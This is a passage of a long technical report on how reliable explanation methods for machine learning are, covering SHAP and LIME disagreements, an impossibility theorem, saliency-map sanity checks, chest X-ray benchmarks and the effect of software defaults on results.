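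Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the least popular method in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. A match with intuition is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model, because it shows only that the explanation is plausible.

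Fourteen participants said they had met conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. Only two proposed to measure which explanation matched the model better. The paper's summary combines the first two groups into a figure of 86%, or 12 people.

One response is to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way to do this, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. The training could produce models that behave more simply around each case, but a bank would still need separate evidence that the explanation the methods agree on is faithful to the model. The paper treats explanations as one signal alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model, a more modest role than establishing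 why someone was refused a loan.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some questions defeat the scores even when the analyst has computed them perfectly. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, concerns questions about how a model behaves near a particular case, such as whether its output would rise if the applicant earned slightly more. It has conditions on the method, the models and the reference data:

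- The method satisfies the efficiency axiom, which Bilodeau and colleagues call completeness, and the linearity axiom. SHAP satisfies both.
- The possible models are varied enough to change direction from one range of inputs to another. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not.
- Some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.

Under these conditions, no rule for answering the question from the scores alone can guarantee a better result than random guessing. Take any rule that looks at the scores and answers "rises" or "falls". Its sensitivity is the probability that it answers "rises" for a model whose output rises, and its specificity is the probability that it answers "falls" for a model whose output falls, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. The theorem states that

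sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A person who ignores the scores and flips a coin already achieves a sum of 1.

Two invented models with income as their only input show why. The reference data contain two people, who earn £20,000 and £40,000, and the applicant earns £30,000. The table gives each model's estimated chance of approval.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 (reference) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
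| £30,000 (applicant) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £32,000 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| £40,000 (reference) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both models predict 0.5 for the applicant and average 0.3 over the reference data, so completeness means the income score is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 in both. But a £2,000 raise helps the applicant under model A and hurts under model B. Anyone who sees only the score must give the same answer for both models, so they will be wrong about one. Guessing at random doesn't help, because someone who says "rises" with probability p is right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1 − p, which is half the time on average.

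This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP usually gives bad advice, and an analyst who knows more about the model may do better. If the model is linear, for example, dividing a feature's SHAP score by the feature's distance from its average gives the slope exactly. Ragodos and colleagues tested this repair. It has no such guarantee for a neural network, because the same score can come from a rising curve or a falling one.

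Under the theorem, the bank can still simply enter £32,000 and see what the model predicts. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs, which they found can work better than many complex attribution methods. Cickovic and Serafino also suggest examining how a model responds to structured "what if" changes. These checks can still involve unrealistic combinations of inputs.

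### How data scientists read the charts

Even a suitable and accurate score can mislead someone who misreads it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted problems in US census data and watched 11 people at a large technology company examine a model trained on it. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

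Data scientists had described the planted problems as common. In one, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so that predicted income jumped at 38. Only four participants spotted it. One participant who saw the spike wrote that the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". Only three noticed that the data contained the same information about education twice, and one noticed that three labels for federal employees meant the same thing. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

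Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant in a chart explaining one prediction, and 1.9% could do so for a chart of overall feature importance. Some participants saw false charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. Those participants had less confidence in the model, but few voiced suspicions. They rated the model about as ready for deployment as participants who saw the real charts did.

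Some of this trust came from the tools' popularity. One of the 11 people in the first study reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right", and another, who did not fully understand SHAP values, was reassured by how many people used them. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies that found similar misuse and over-trust among both practitioners and members of the public.

The 2020 experiments had no group that worked without a tool, so they cannot show whether the charts made people worse at finding problems. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding, which supports Rudin's case for readable models. But the GAM and SHAP charts described different models and looked different, so something other than the mathematics of SHAP may have confused people. People with more machine learning experience also read the charts more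 accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Better charts and training might therefore fix part of the problem. Krishna and colleagues note that people can manipulate explanations, so better charts and training would also matter for security.

### Where the methods hold up

In some tests, SHAP has recovered a structure that the researchers had built in. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) used three blocks of correlated features, with each block influencing the outcome by a different amount. When the researchers averaged the scores within each block, both SHAP and the new method that the paper proposes put the blocks in the correct order. This fits the earlier example in which a model splits the weight of income between income and postcode. The scores for the individual features mislead anyone who wants to know about the data, but together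 they still account for the full weight of income.

Cickovic and Serafino also favour reporting scores for groups of features, such as credit behaviour or demographics. They add that defining sensible groups among many correlated features can be a research task in itself. Grouping also hides details an applicant may need. For example, a high score for demographics would not show whether the model relied on age or marital status.

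Conditional and causal versions of SHAP offer another way to handle correlation, but Cickovic and Serafino regard both as too computationally demanding and fragile for routine use with many features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also shows that switching between independent and conditional Shapley values can change the scores by any factor for some models with perfectly correlated features. The paper therefore treats a score's dependence on reference data as a failure only if researchers do not state which data they used, or if they present the score as the one correct answer. That defence is reasonable, but it requires users to read the caveats. Textbooks already warn about correlated features, but Cickovic and Serafino say that people often overlook the warnings.

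SHAP is safer to rely on when its results suggest a change that the developer can test. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) started with the 25 features that SHAP ranked highest and looked for highly correlated pairs. It dropped the lower-ranked feature of each pair until 20 features remained, but kept the top ten because removing one of them often made the model perform worse. A developer using this procedure doesn't have to trust the exact scores, since retraining the model shows whether a feature was worth keeping. Developers could likewise check the data for the possible problem that LIME identified in the newsgroup model.

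*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) built a fairness audit on explanation scores and found that, on synthetic data, its results were more stable with SHAP than with LIME. This supports choosing SHAP over LIME for this audit, though stable scores do not necessarily reflect how the model works.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) found that SHAP's performance depended heavily on the task. The researchers applied SHAP to the learned features of a sparse autoencoder rather than to input variables. They made 100 pairs of nearly identical texts by removing or inserting words, and checked whether SHAP could identify the features that the edit had affected. They scored it by the probability that it ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For inserted words, SHAP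 scored 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a simpler ranking based on the weights of a linear probe, a basic classifier trained on the same features. For removed words, both were close to chance, with SHAP at 0.52 and the simpler ranking at 0.50.

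## Saliency maps and the tests that some of them fail

Most saliency maps for images use the calculations inside the network, so unlike LIME and KernelSHAP, they can score every pixel without running the model on thousands of altered copies of the image. Medical researchers use them widely. In a typical case, a network looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and a doctor wants to know which part of the image raised the score. But Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some popular maps hardly change when random numbers replace all the network's learned weights.

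### Four ways to compute a map

Suppose the network gives an image x a score S for the class "collapsed lung". The plain gradient, which Simonyan and colleagues used for their maps in 2013, gives pixel i the value

∂S/∂xᵢ

A pixel's gradient is how fast the class score rises or falls as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all the pixels at once by working back from the score through the layers. Saliency maps made from these gradients tend to look grainy and can miss pixels that matter. For example, if the score is min(x, 1), where x is a pixel's value, then at x = 2 the gradient is zero because making the pixel slightly brighter doesn't change the score. Yet turning the pixel black would lower the score from 1 to 0.

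Integrated Gradients deals with this problem by comparing the image with a reference image x̄, typically an all-black one. The method moves from the reference image to the real one in small steps, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, so the pixel's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the amount it adds to S.

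Guided Backprop changes how the signal travels back through the network's ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Ordinary backpropagation stops the signal at any unit that was inactive. Guided Backprop also stops it wherever the signal itself is negative:

Rˡ = [Rˡ⁺¹ > 0] · [fˡ > 0] · Rˡ⁺¹

Here fˡ is the unit's activation, Rˡ⁺¹ is the signal arriving from the layer above, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units, and brightening it raises the score by 2 through one unit and lowers it by 3 through the other. The plain gradient is 2 − 3 = −1. Guided Backprop drops the −3 and gives the pixel +2. Its maps are much cleaner than plain gradient maps, but in this case the sign is wrong.

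Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer holds many small grids of activations, Aᵏ, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the score over its Z cells, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps the positive part:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Software then enlarges the result to cover the image. Many networks reduce a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and the map is blurry. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backprop map to add fine detail.

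### Judging maps by eye

Developers of new methods had no known correct map to compare against, so they relied heavily on how their maps looked. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that Guided Backprop's maps are more attractive than the plain gradient's, but that it is unclear in what sense they are better. Some researchers did use numerical tests, such as altering the highlighted pixels or checking whether a map highlighted the object in the picture.

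Judging saliency maps by eye is unreliable because people already know what they hope to see. If a network labels a photograph "bird", any map that traces the bird looks like a good explanation. To illustrate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, so it cannot explain a classification. Yet its pictures looked strikingly like some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backprop and its variants.

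### Scrambling the weights

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, the map should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo and colleagues' main test used Inception v3, a network trained to recognize objects in ImageNet photos. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output and working down to the first layer, and recomputed each map at every stage. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

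They compared the maps before and after scrambling in four ways:

- Spearman's rank correlation between the pixel scores, with their signs.
- The same correlation after dropping the signs.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and equals 1 for identical pictures.
- The correlation between the edge directions in the two maps.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed a great deal. The Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed on any network, however much of it was random. In a medical example, the researchers scrambled an entire network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, and the Guided Backprop map looked virtually the same as before.

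Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of the bird remained visible after many stages of scrambling. The correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but when they were included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than later summaries suggest. On the ImageNet network, its SSIM scores remained among the highest, along with those of the two guided methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing, and notes that the scores sometimes conflicted with how the maps looked.

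### Retraining on random labels

The other test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a zero might be labeled "seven". A large network can still memorize the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images, although it could only guess on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Since the first network had learned nothing general about digits, its maps should look different if they explain how digits relate to their labels.

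The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop's maps changed too, but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero. The signs in the Integrated Gradients maps changed, but the digit stayed easy to recognize, and the researchers warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. If a map looks the same when the model is trained on scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot show how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

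### Why a map can look right and ignore the model

For Integrated Gradients the cause is multiplication by the input. When the reference image is black, every black pixel gets a score of zero, whatever the weights are. Take six pixels, two black and four white, and suppose that scrambling changes their scores as follows:

| | Black | Black | White | White | White | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
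| Trained network | 0 | 0 | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Scrambled network | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −1 |

The rank correlation between the rows is 0.06 when the scores keep their signs, so the two maps are almost unrelated. It rises to 0.82 without the signs, because the white pixels still stand out from the black ones. A display that shows only the size of each score would show the same white shape for both maps.

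Guided Backprop keeps the outline for another reason. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter followed by ReLU units. Where the image is uniform, neighbouring units are all active or all inactive, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. Edges can therefore show up even if the filter is random. In a deep network with random weights, positive and negative signals largely cancel and leave something close to noise. Guided Backprop removes the negative signals, so less cancels out and more of the image shows through. In theoretical work, Weili Nie and colleagues found that Guided Backprop partly reconstructs its input under certain conditions. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its blob by that reconstruction, so its map also shows the fine detail.

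### Objections to the tests

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods failing these tests cannot help with tasks such as debugging a model. Yona and Greenfeld reply that the choice of images may have caused the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network may respond mainly to it, and a correct map for the trained network should highlight it too. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked correctly.

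To separate the two explanations, they designed tasks in which the trained network should attend to only part of the picture:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. On intact digits, its Guided Backprop maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- They added a rectangle or a circle to some digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Each was right 99% of the time, and the maps highlighted the object that each network needed.
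- They placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. Its maps marked the espresso, while those of an untrained network marked both photographs.

Guided Backprop did as well as the plain gradient in every comparison, so it does respond to what a network has learned, at least on some tasks. It is still unsafe to use on an ordinary photograph of a single object, because its map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should explain a model with a map that is independent of it. They object that both methods pass the test once the tasks are well chosen, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

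Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measure of similarity and to the order of scrambling. For two patches A and B, SSIM includes the product

(2μₐμ_b + C₁)/(μₐ² + μ_b² + C₁) × (2σₐ_b + C₂)/(σₐ² + σ_b² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σₐ_b the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Suppose the means are equal, both variances are 1 and the constants are negligible. If the covariance is 0.5, the product is about 0.5. If both maps are pure random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the product. The test rewards low similarity, so a method that ignores the network and prints noise gets close to the best possible score. Gradient maps resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that this helps to explain why they do so well.

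Scrambling from the output downwards also leaves the early layers intact until late in the test. If those layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, scrambled or not, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the later layers are scrambled. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues found that in one such network, ResNet-34, class scores before and after scrambling a single layer were still clearly correlated. The model had changed less than the test assumes, so a faithful map should have changed less too.

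These points explain why a good map might change slowly during the early stages, but not why Guided Backprop's maps stayed much the same after entire networks were scrambled. Yona and Greenfeld's objection is more relevant to that result.

Binder and colleagues also tested the maps by blurring the highest-scoring regions and recording how the prediction changed. Guided Backprop did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of its ranking in the scrambling test. This is evidence in favour of Guided Backprop, but it isn't decisive. When a photograph shows one object, blurring that object will hurt almost any prediction, so even a map that mostly traces outlines could do fairly well.

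Later work also revised the result for Integrated Gradients, whose apparent failure in 2018 came partly from how researchers had processed the maps. In their summary of earlier criticism, Binder and colleagues include a study that kept the signs of the scores throughout, and in that study the method passed. Other researchers found that results for the plain gradient and Guided Backprop depend on the network and the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to networks that locate objects in a picture, testing particular combinations of detector and method.

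### What a pass is worth

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the scrambling test as necessary for even the simplest method. Passing is not sufficient, because random noise also passes. A pass shows that the map depends on the weights, or at least that it changes when they are scrambled, but not that the network relied on the highlighted pixels.

Failing the test is more informative than passing it, provided that the task allows the map to change. A failure shows that the map would look much the same for a useless network, so a developer could not use it to tell whether training had worked. Adebayo and colleagues described their paper as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Researchers have since run similar checks beyond images, including on sparse autoencoders.

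### Tests on chest X-rays

Medical images allow another kind of test, because radiologists can outline the abnormality and researchers can check whether the map highlights it. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight maps on two public collections of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lungs and one for pneumonia. They measured accuracy with the area under the precision-recall curve, which equals 1 when every pixel inside the outline scores higher than every pixel outside it.

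As a baseline, they averaged the outlines from earlier patients into a single mask and used it for everyone, whatever the patient's own X-ray showed. They also trained networks specifically to locate the abnormality.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency map | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate | 0.404 | 0.596 |

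XRAI, which applies Integrated Gradients to whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only map that significantly beat the average mask. Grad-CAM did about as well as the mask on collapsed lungs. SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradient over noisy copies of the image, located pneumonia better when the network was random than when it was trained.

Arun and colleagues also ran the scrambling test, with a stricter definition of a pass. After complete scrambling, a map had to be less similar to the original than two maps of different patients typically are to each other. Grad-CAM and both guided methods passed on both collections, while the plain gradient passed on pneumonia but failed on collapsed lungs. The collapsed-lung result reversed the 2018 finding, in which the plain gradient passed and Guided Backprop failed. The stricter definition may partly explain the reversal. Chest X-rays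 share a layout, so methods that trace outlines could produce similar maps for different patients, which makes the threshold easier to meet. The threshold is harder to meet for methods that produce noisy maps, because those maps differ from patient to patient.

XRAI was the best at finding disease but failed the scrambling test on both collections. A map that finds the diseased area is useful for pointing to it, but may not faithfully show what the network relied on. As Arun and colleagues acknowledge, a faithful map can also score poorly at finding disease. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, and a network may learn to rely on the tube. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and miss the lung.

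In a larger comparison, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured seven methods against radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test images, and three others did the same task independently, which showed how closely human experts agree. The researchers used two measures:

- Overlap is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together.
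- Hit rate is how often the single most important point falls inside the correct outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the most accurate of the seven saliency methods, but on average its overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, overlap was 76.2% worse. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), Grad-CAM's overlap was significantly better than the radiologists'.

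Even when the network was accurate, its map could point to the wrong place. The model scored 0.969 out of 1 at recognizing medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but the point Grad-CAM marked as most important landed on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues say they cannot easily tell whether such errors come from the map or the model. Grad-CAM may have misdescribed the network, or it may have correctly shown that the network relied on other parts of the image.

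Three-dimensional scans are harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which method had made them. Of these, 37 highlighted the correct slice of the scan, and none accurately marked the core of the lesion. The evaluation used only one rater and was part of the case for a rival method, but the result is consistent with the coarse grid on which Grad-CAM computes its maps.

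Arun and colleagues recommend that hospitals that want to locate abnormalities use a network trained to do so. Such a network suits that purpose better than any saliency map, but it needs training images that experts have outlined, while the network behind a saliency map needs only a diagnosis for each image. Where nobody can pay for the outlines, a rough map may be the only option.

### Cues that nobody suspects

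Many developers use explanations to check whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. LIME exposed such reliance in the newsgroup model, where the irrelevant words were easy to recognize. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also work when the user has no particular cue in mind. They planted artificial cues in image data, trained models that demonstrably relied on those cues, and tested three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, explanations based on human concepts, and rankings of the training examples behind a prediction.

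None of the three was effective when the user did not know the cue in advance. Cues that are not visible as objects, such as a blurred background, were especially hard to detect. A heat map can show that the background matters, but not that the blur matters rather than the scenery. The attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model depended on a planted cue when it did not.

Chest X-rays contain some cues that appear in one place and others that affect the whole image. A chest tube is visible in one place, so a radiologist who suspects the network relies on it can check whether the map highlights it. But portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move, change the look of the whole image. If a network uses that difference to predict pneumonia, the map has no single place to highlight.

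*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. It compares the explanations of models that rely on a cue with those of models that do not. This fairly tests whether the explanations carry any information about the cue, but it is less realistic for hospitals, because a hospital with one suspect model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

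### What researchers do now

Some developers of new methods now use the 2018 tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier and checks its maps by scrambling its layers one after another. The maps became less similar to the originals, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't establish that, because noise would have produced the same fall in similarity.

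Researchers who apply existing methods to medical images often check the maps less thoroughly. In a tuberculosis study, *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, the researchers looked at a small selection of Grad-CAM and XRAI maps without expert outlines to compare them with. They accurately described this step as mainly exploratory.

Ghauth and Kustiawan (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Cancer Classification in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 46 studies published since 2020 and found Grad-CAM in 34 of them. They attribute its dominance to how easily it fits into convolutional networks. Fotopoulos (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies published up to the end of 2024. Of the 163 that relied on visual explanations, 73 used Grad-CAM or a close relative, although SHAP now rivals the visual methods. Fotopoulos also cites ease of implementation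 as a reason for Grad-CAM's use. These explanations are interpretations, as the reviewers did not ask researchers why they had chosen the method.

Grad-CAM was one of the methods that passed the tests in the 2018 paper, and it did best in the comparison with radiologists. A researcher who read both papers and chose Grad-CAM would have been following the evidence, so its popularity does not show that researchers ignored the 2018 paper.

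The case against using Grad-CAM by default is stronger where alternatives exist. Ghauth and Kustiawan rank two newer variants, Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM, above the original for their clearer and more reliable maps, yet only 12 of the 46 studies used Grad-CAM++ and 6 used ScoreCAM. This suggests habit, although Saporta and colleagues found the original generally more accurate than Grad-CAM++. The mismatch is clearer for vision transformers, networks that spread information across the whole image instead of keeping it in a grid. Eight of the 46 studies used these networks, alone or combined with convolutional networks. According to Ghauth and Kustiawan, Grad-CAM and its variants often give diffuse or irrelevant maps for vision transformers, but some researchers apply them anyway.

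Researchers still mostly validate the maps by looking at them, as they did in 27 of the 46 studies. Ten studies involved clinical experts, eight combined visual and numerical methods, and five used only numerical methods, with some studies counted more than once. These figures overstate how often researchers evaluate their maps, because Ghauth and Kustiawan excluded studies that had not evaluated their explanations. Most of the numerical checks measured how much the maps overlapped with the tumour, and fewer tested whether the highlighted pixels affected the prediction.

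Fotopoulos included studies that had not evaluated their explanations, and found that 193 of the 371 studies, or 52%, reported some validation. In 104 of these, the validation was mainly experts or users judging whether the explanation made sense, which tests plausibility. Only ten relied on quantitative metrics, and most of those metrics measured how well the model predicted cancer, so a study could count as having validated its explanations after testing only its predictions.

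## Software that makes some methods the easy choice

Both reviews of cancer imaging gave ease of implementation as a reason for Grad-CAM's popularity. LIME and SHAP are also easy to run. An analyst can install either with one command and get a chart from a few lines of code. That code leaves most settings at their defaults, and some of those settings can change which features rank highest.

### From research code to standard packages

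LIME's developers released their first package on 24 March 2016, according to the Python Package Index (PyPI, 2016), from which most Python users install software. Their latest version dates from June 2020. SHAP's code repository dates from 22 November 2016, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects. SHAP's developers still update their package and released version 0.54.1 in October 2026.

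Developers also added SHAP to model-building libraries. Gradient boosting, a common way to model tabular data, trains many small decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The developers of LightGBM, a gradient-boosting library, added SHAP values on 14 August 2017, the year Lundberg and Lee published the method. In XGBoost, a rival library, users can get SHAP values just by adding `pred_contribs=True` to the prediction command, as a post in the forum thread *Expose TreeShap feature contribution* shows. XGBoost's developers later made TreeSHAP run on graphics processors. A bank that already uses one of these libraries can therefore compute SHAP values without installing anything else.

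Similar tools exist for neural networks. The shap package includes an explainer that builds on Integrated Gradients, and the package's PyPI page shows how to draw its heat maps for two photographs. Captum, a library for networks built with PyTorch, includes its own version of LIME. By default, Captum's version makes 50 altered copies of the input, whereas the original LIME package makes 5,000 for tabular data and 1,000 for an image, so two analysts who both report "LIME scores" may have used very different numbers of samples.

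### What download counts measure

In late April 2026, DepScope, a service that rates Python packages, listed 3.34 million weekly downloads for *shap* and 110,000 for *lime*, about a thirtieth as many. Around May 2026, a public leaderboard listed 12.3 million downloads of *shap* over 30 days. ClickHouse had listed 7.5 million a month in 2025, though it and the leaderboard may count downloads differently.

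These figures measure downloads, not people. Many companies test their software automatically after every change, often on a fresh machine that downloads each package again. PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap* states that its counts may include this traffic and downloads by mirrors, which are copies of the whole index. Other packages also install shap automatically, and code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* lists 298 that depend on it. For example, PyPI Stats' *model-explain* lists both lime and shap as requirements, so someone who installs that small package only to draw saliency maps still adds to both counts.

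Downloads can also understate use. Someone who gets SHAP values directly from XGBoost never downloads shap, and a bank that installs shap once can use it to explain a million loans. Salih and colleagues instead compared ten explanation methods by their GitHub stars, which developers give to projects they like, and found that SHAP and LIME had the most. Together, the figures are good evidence that shap is more widely installed than lime, but they don't cover what questions people use either package to answer.

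### One call, step by step

Suppose an analyst at the bank has trained an XGBoost model to predict default and wants to know which features matter most. With the applicants' data in a table called `applicants`, the analyst types:

```
explainer = shap.Explainer(model, applicants)
scores = explainer(applicants)
shap.plots.beeswarm(scores)
```

The result is a beeswarm plot with a row for each feature and, in each row, a dot for each applicant. A dot's horizontal position shows the applicant's SHAP score for that feature, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low.

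The analyst did not choose an algorithm, so SHAP used one suited to the model, as described in its documentation. For XGBoost, that is TreeSHAP.

The analyst may not realise that including `applicants` in the first line also selected a definition of the scores. According to SHAP's documentation for tree models, TreeSHAP uses independent filling-in when it is given reference data and its branch-following version when it is not. The first example on the package's PyPI page omits the reference data, while SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, an official tutorial, includes it. Analysts who copy different examples will compute different versions of SHAP, and their rankings may differ if the features are correlated. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) explains the independent version in detail, partly so that users do not treat TreeSHAP as "a black box to explain a black box".

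SHAP's standard setting also limits the reference data to a sample of 100 rows, even if the table has 50,000. In a model that adds up unrelated features with equal weights, an applicant might be 1.0 standard deviations above average on debt and 0.9 above average on recent loan applications. With all 50,000 rows, debt gets the higher score. With 100 random rows, each estimated average is typically off by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the two features swap places in roughly one sample out of four. The beeswarm plot changes much less because its ranking averages over all applicants.

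The scores also have a default unit. For an XGBoost classifier, they divide up the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rather than the probability p. Suppose one feature raises the risk for half the applicants from 1% to 2%, and another raises the risk for the other half from 50% to 60%. The first feature ranks higher in log-odds, where the increases are 0.70 and 0.41, but the second ranks higher in probability, where they are 1 and 10 percentage points. The analyst can ask for probabilities, but only if missing features are filled in independently.

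Finally, the plot shows only ten features, ordered by the average size of their SHAP scores. The tutorial points out that this order favours broad effects over rare but large ones. If a past bankruptcy adds 2 to the score of one applicant in a hundred, the average size of its SHAP scores is only about 0.04. A feature that shifts everyone's score by 0.1 would rank above it, and the bankruptcy might not appear on the plot. Adding one argument sorts features by their largest SHAP score instead, which would move the bankruptcy up.

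An analyst who runs KernelSHAP on another kind of model gets different defaults. SHAP's KernelExplainer runs the model 2,048 times per prediction, plus twice for each feature. RAPIDS and Seldon use the same formula in their own versions of KernelSHAP, though Seldon's documentation encourages users to experiment with the number. Since version 0.47.0, SHAP's KernelExplainer has also kept only ten features by default. If a model has 50 features, the other 40 get a score of zero even if the model uses them.

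According to its documentation, LIME by default centres its altered copies of a table row on the average of the data rather than on the applicant. Only the weights therefore make the explanation local. DIANNA, a package that runs LIME for the user, sets the kernel width to 25. In the earlier example with ten features, a copy at distance 3 got a weight of 0.20 under LIME's own default width. At a width of 25 it gets 0.99, so distant copies count almost as much as near ones.

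### Why an easy method gets used for any question

KernelSHAP needs only a function that takes inputs and returns outputs, so it works on almost any model. It also returns a full set of scores whether or not they suit the user's purpose. Other methods require more of the user. An analyst looking for a counterfactual has to decide which features an applicant could change, and a bank that wants to use a readable model has to train one. These steps take time, but they force people to think about what they want to know. An analyst who can skip them may not notice that the method does not fit the question.

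Automated tools can choose the method for the user. Contextual AI, a package that generates reports on models, switches to KernelExplainer when TreeExplainer does not support a model. Its example report includes warnings that the calculation may be slow, but none that correlated features could affect the scores.

Ready-made charts also encourage quick conclusions. In *CLE-SH*, Kim, Lee and Seo (2024) reviewed recent papers that used SHAP and found that many picked out a few "important" features by looking at plots, without testing statistical significance. A chart that stops at ten features makes this easier because it gives researchers a short list without requiring them to justify the cut-off.

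Whether code is available also affects which methods researchers compare. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, found that researchers often compare new variants only with the original. Papers that include another variant often choose S-LIME or BayLIME because code for both is available. Researchers may therefore never test a better variant that lacks usable code.

Some guidance treats availability as a reason to use a method. The appliedAI Institute's *Explainability*, a guide to engineering practices for the EU AI Act, notes that certain methods are easily available in packages and suggests that using them could count as best practice. Its list of key technologies begins with shap and lime. The guide also covers readable models and tests of how a system responds to changes, so it does not present the two packages as sufficient.

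### What conditional and causal SHAP require

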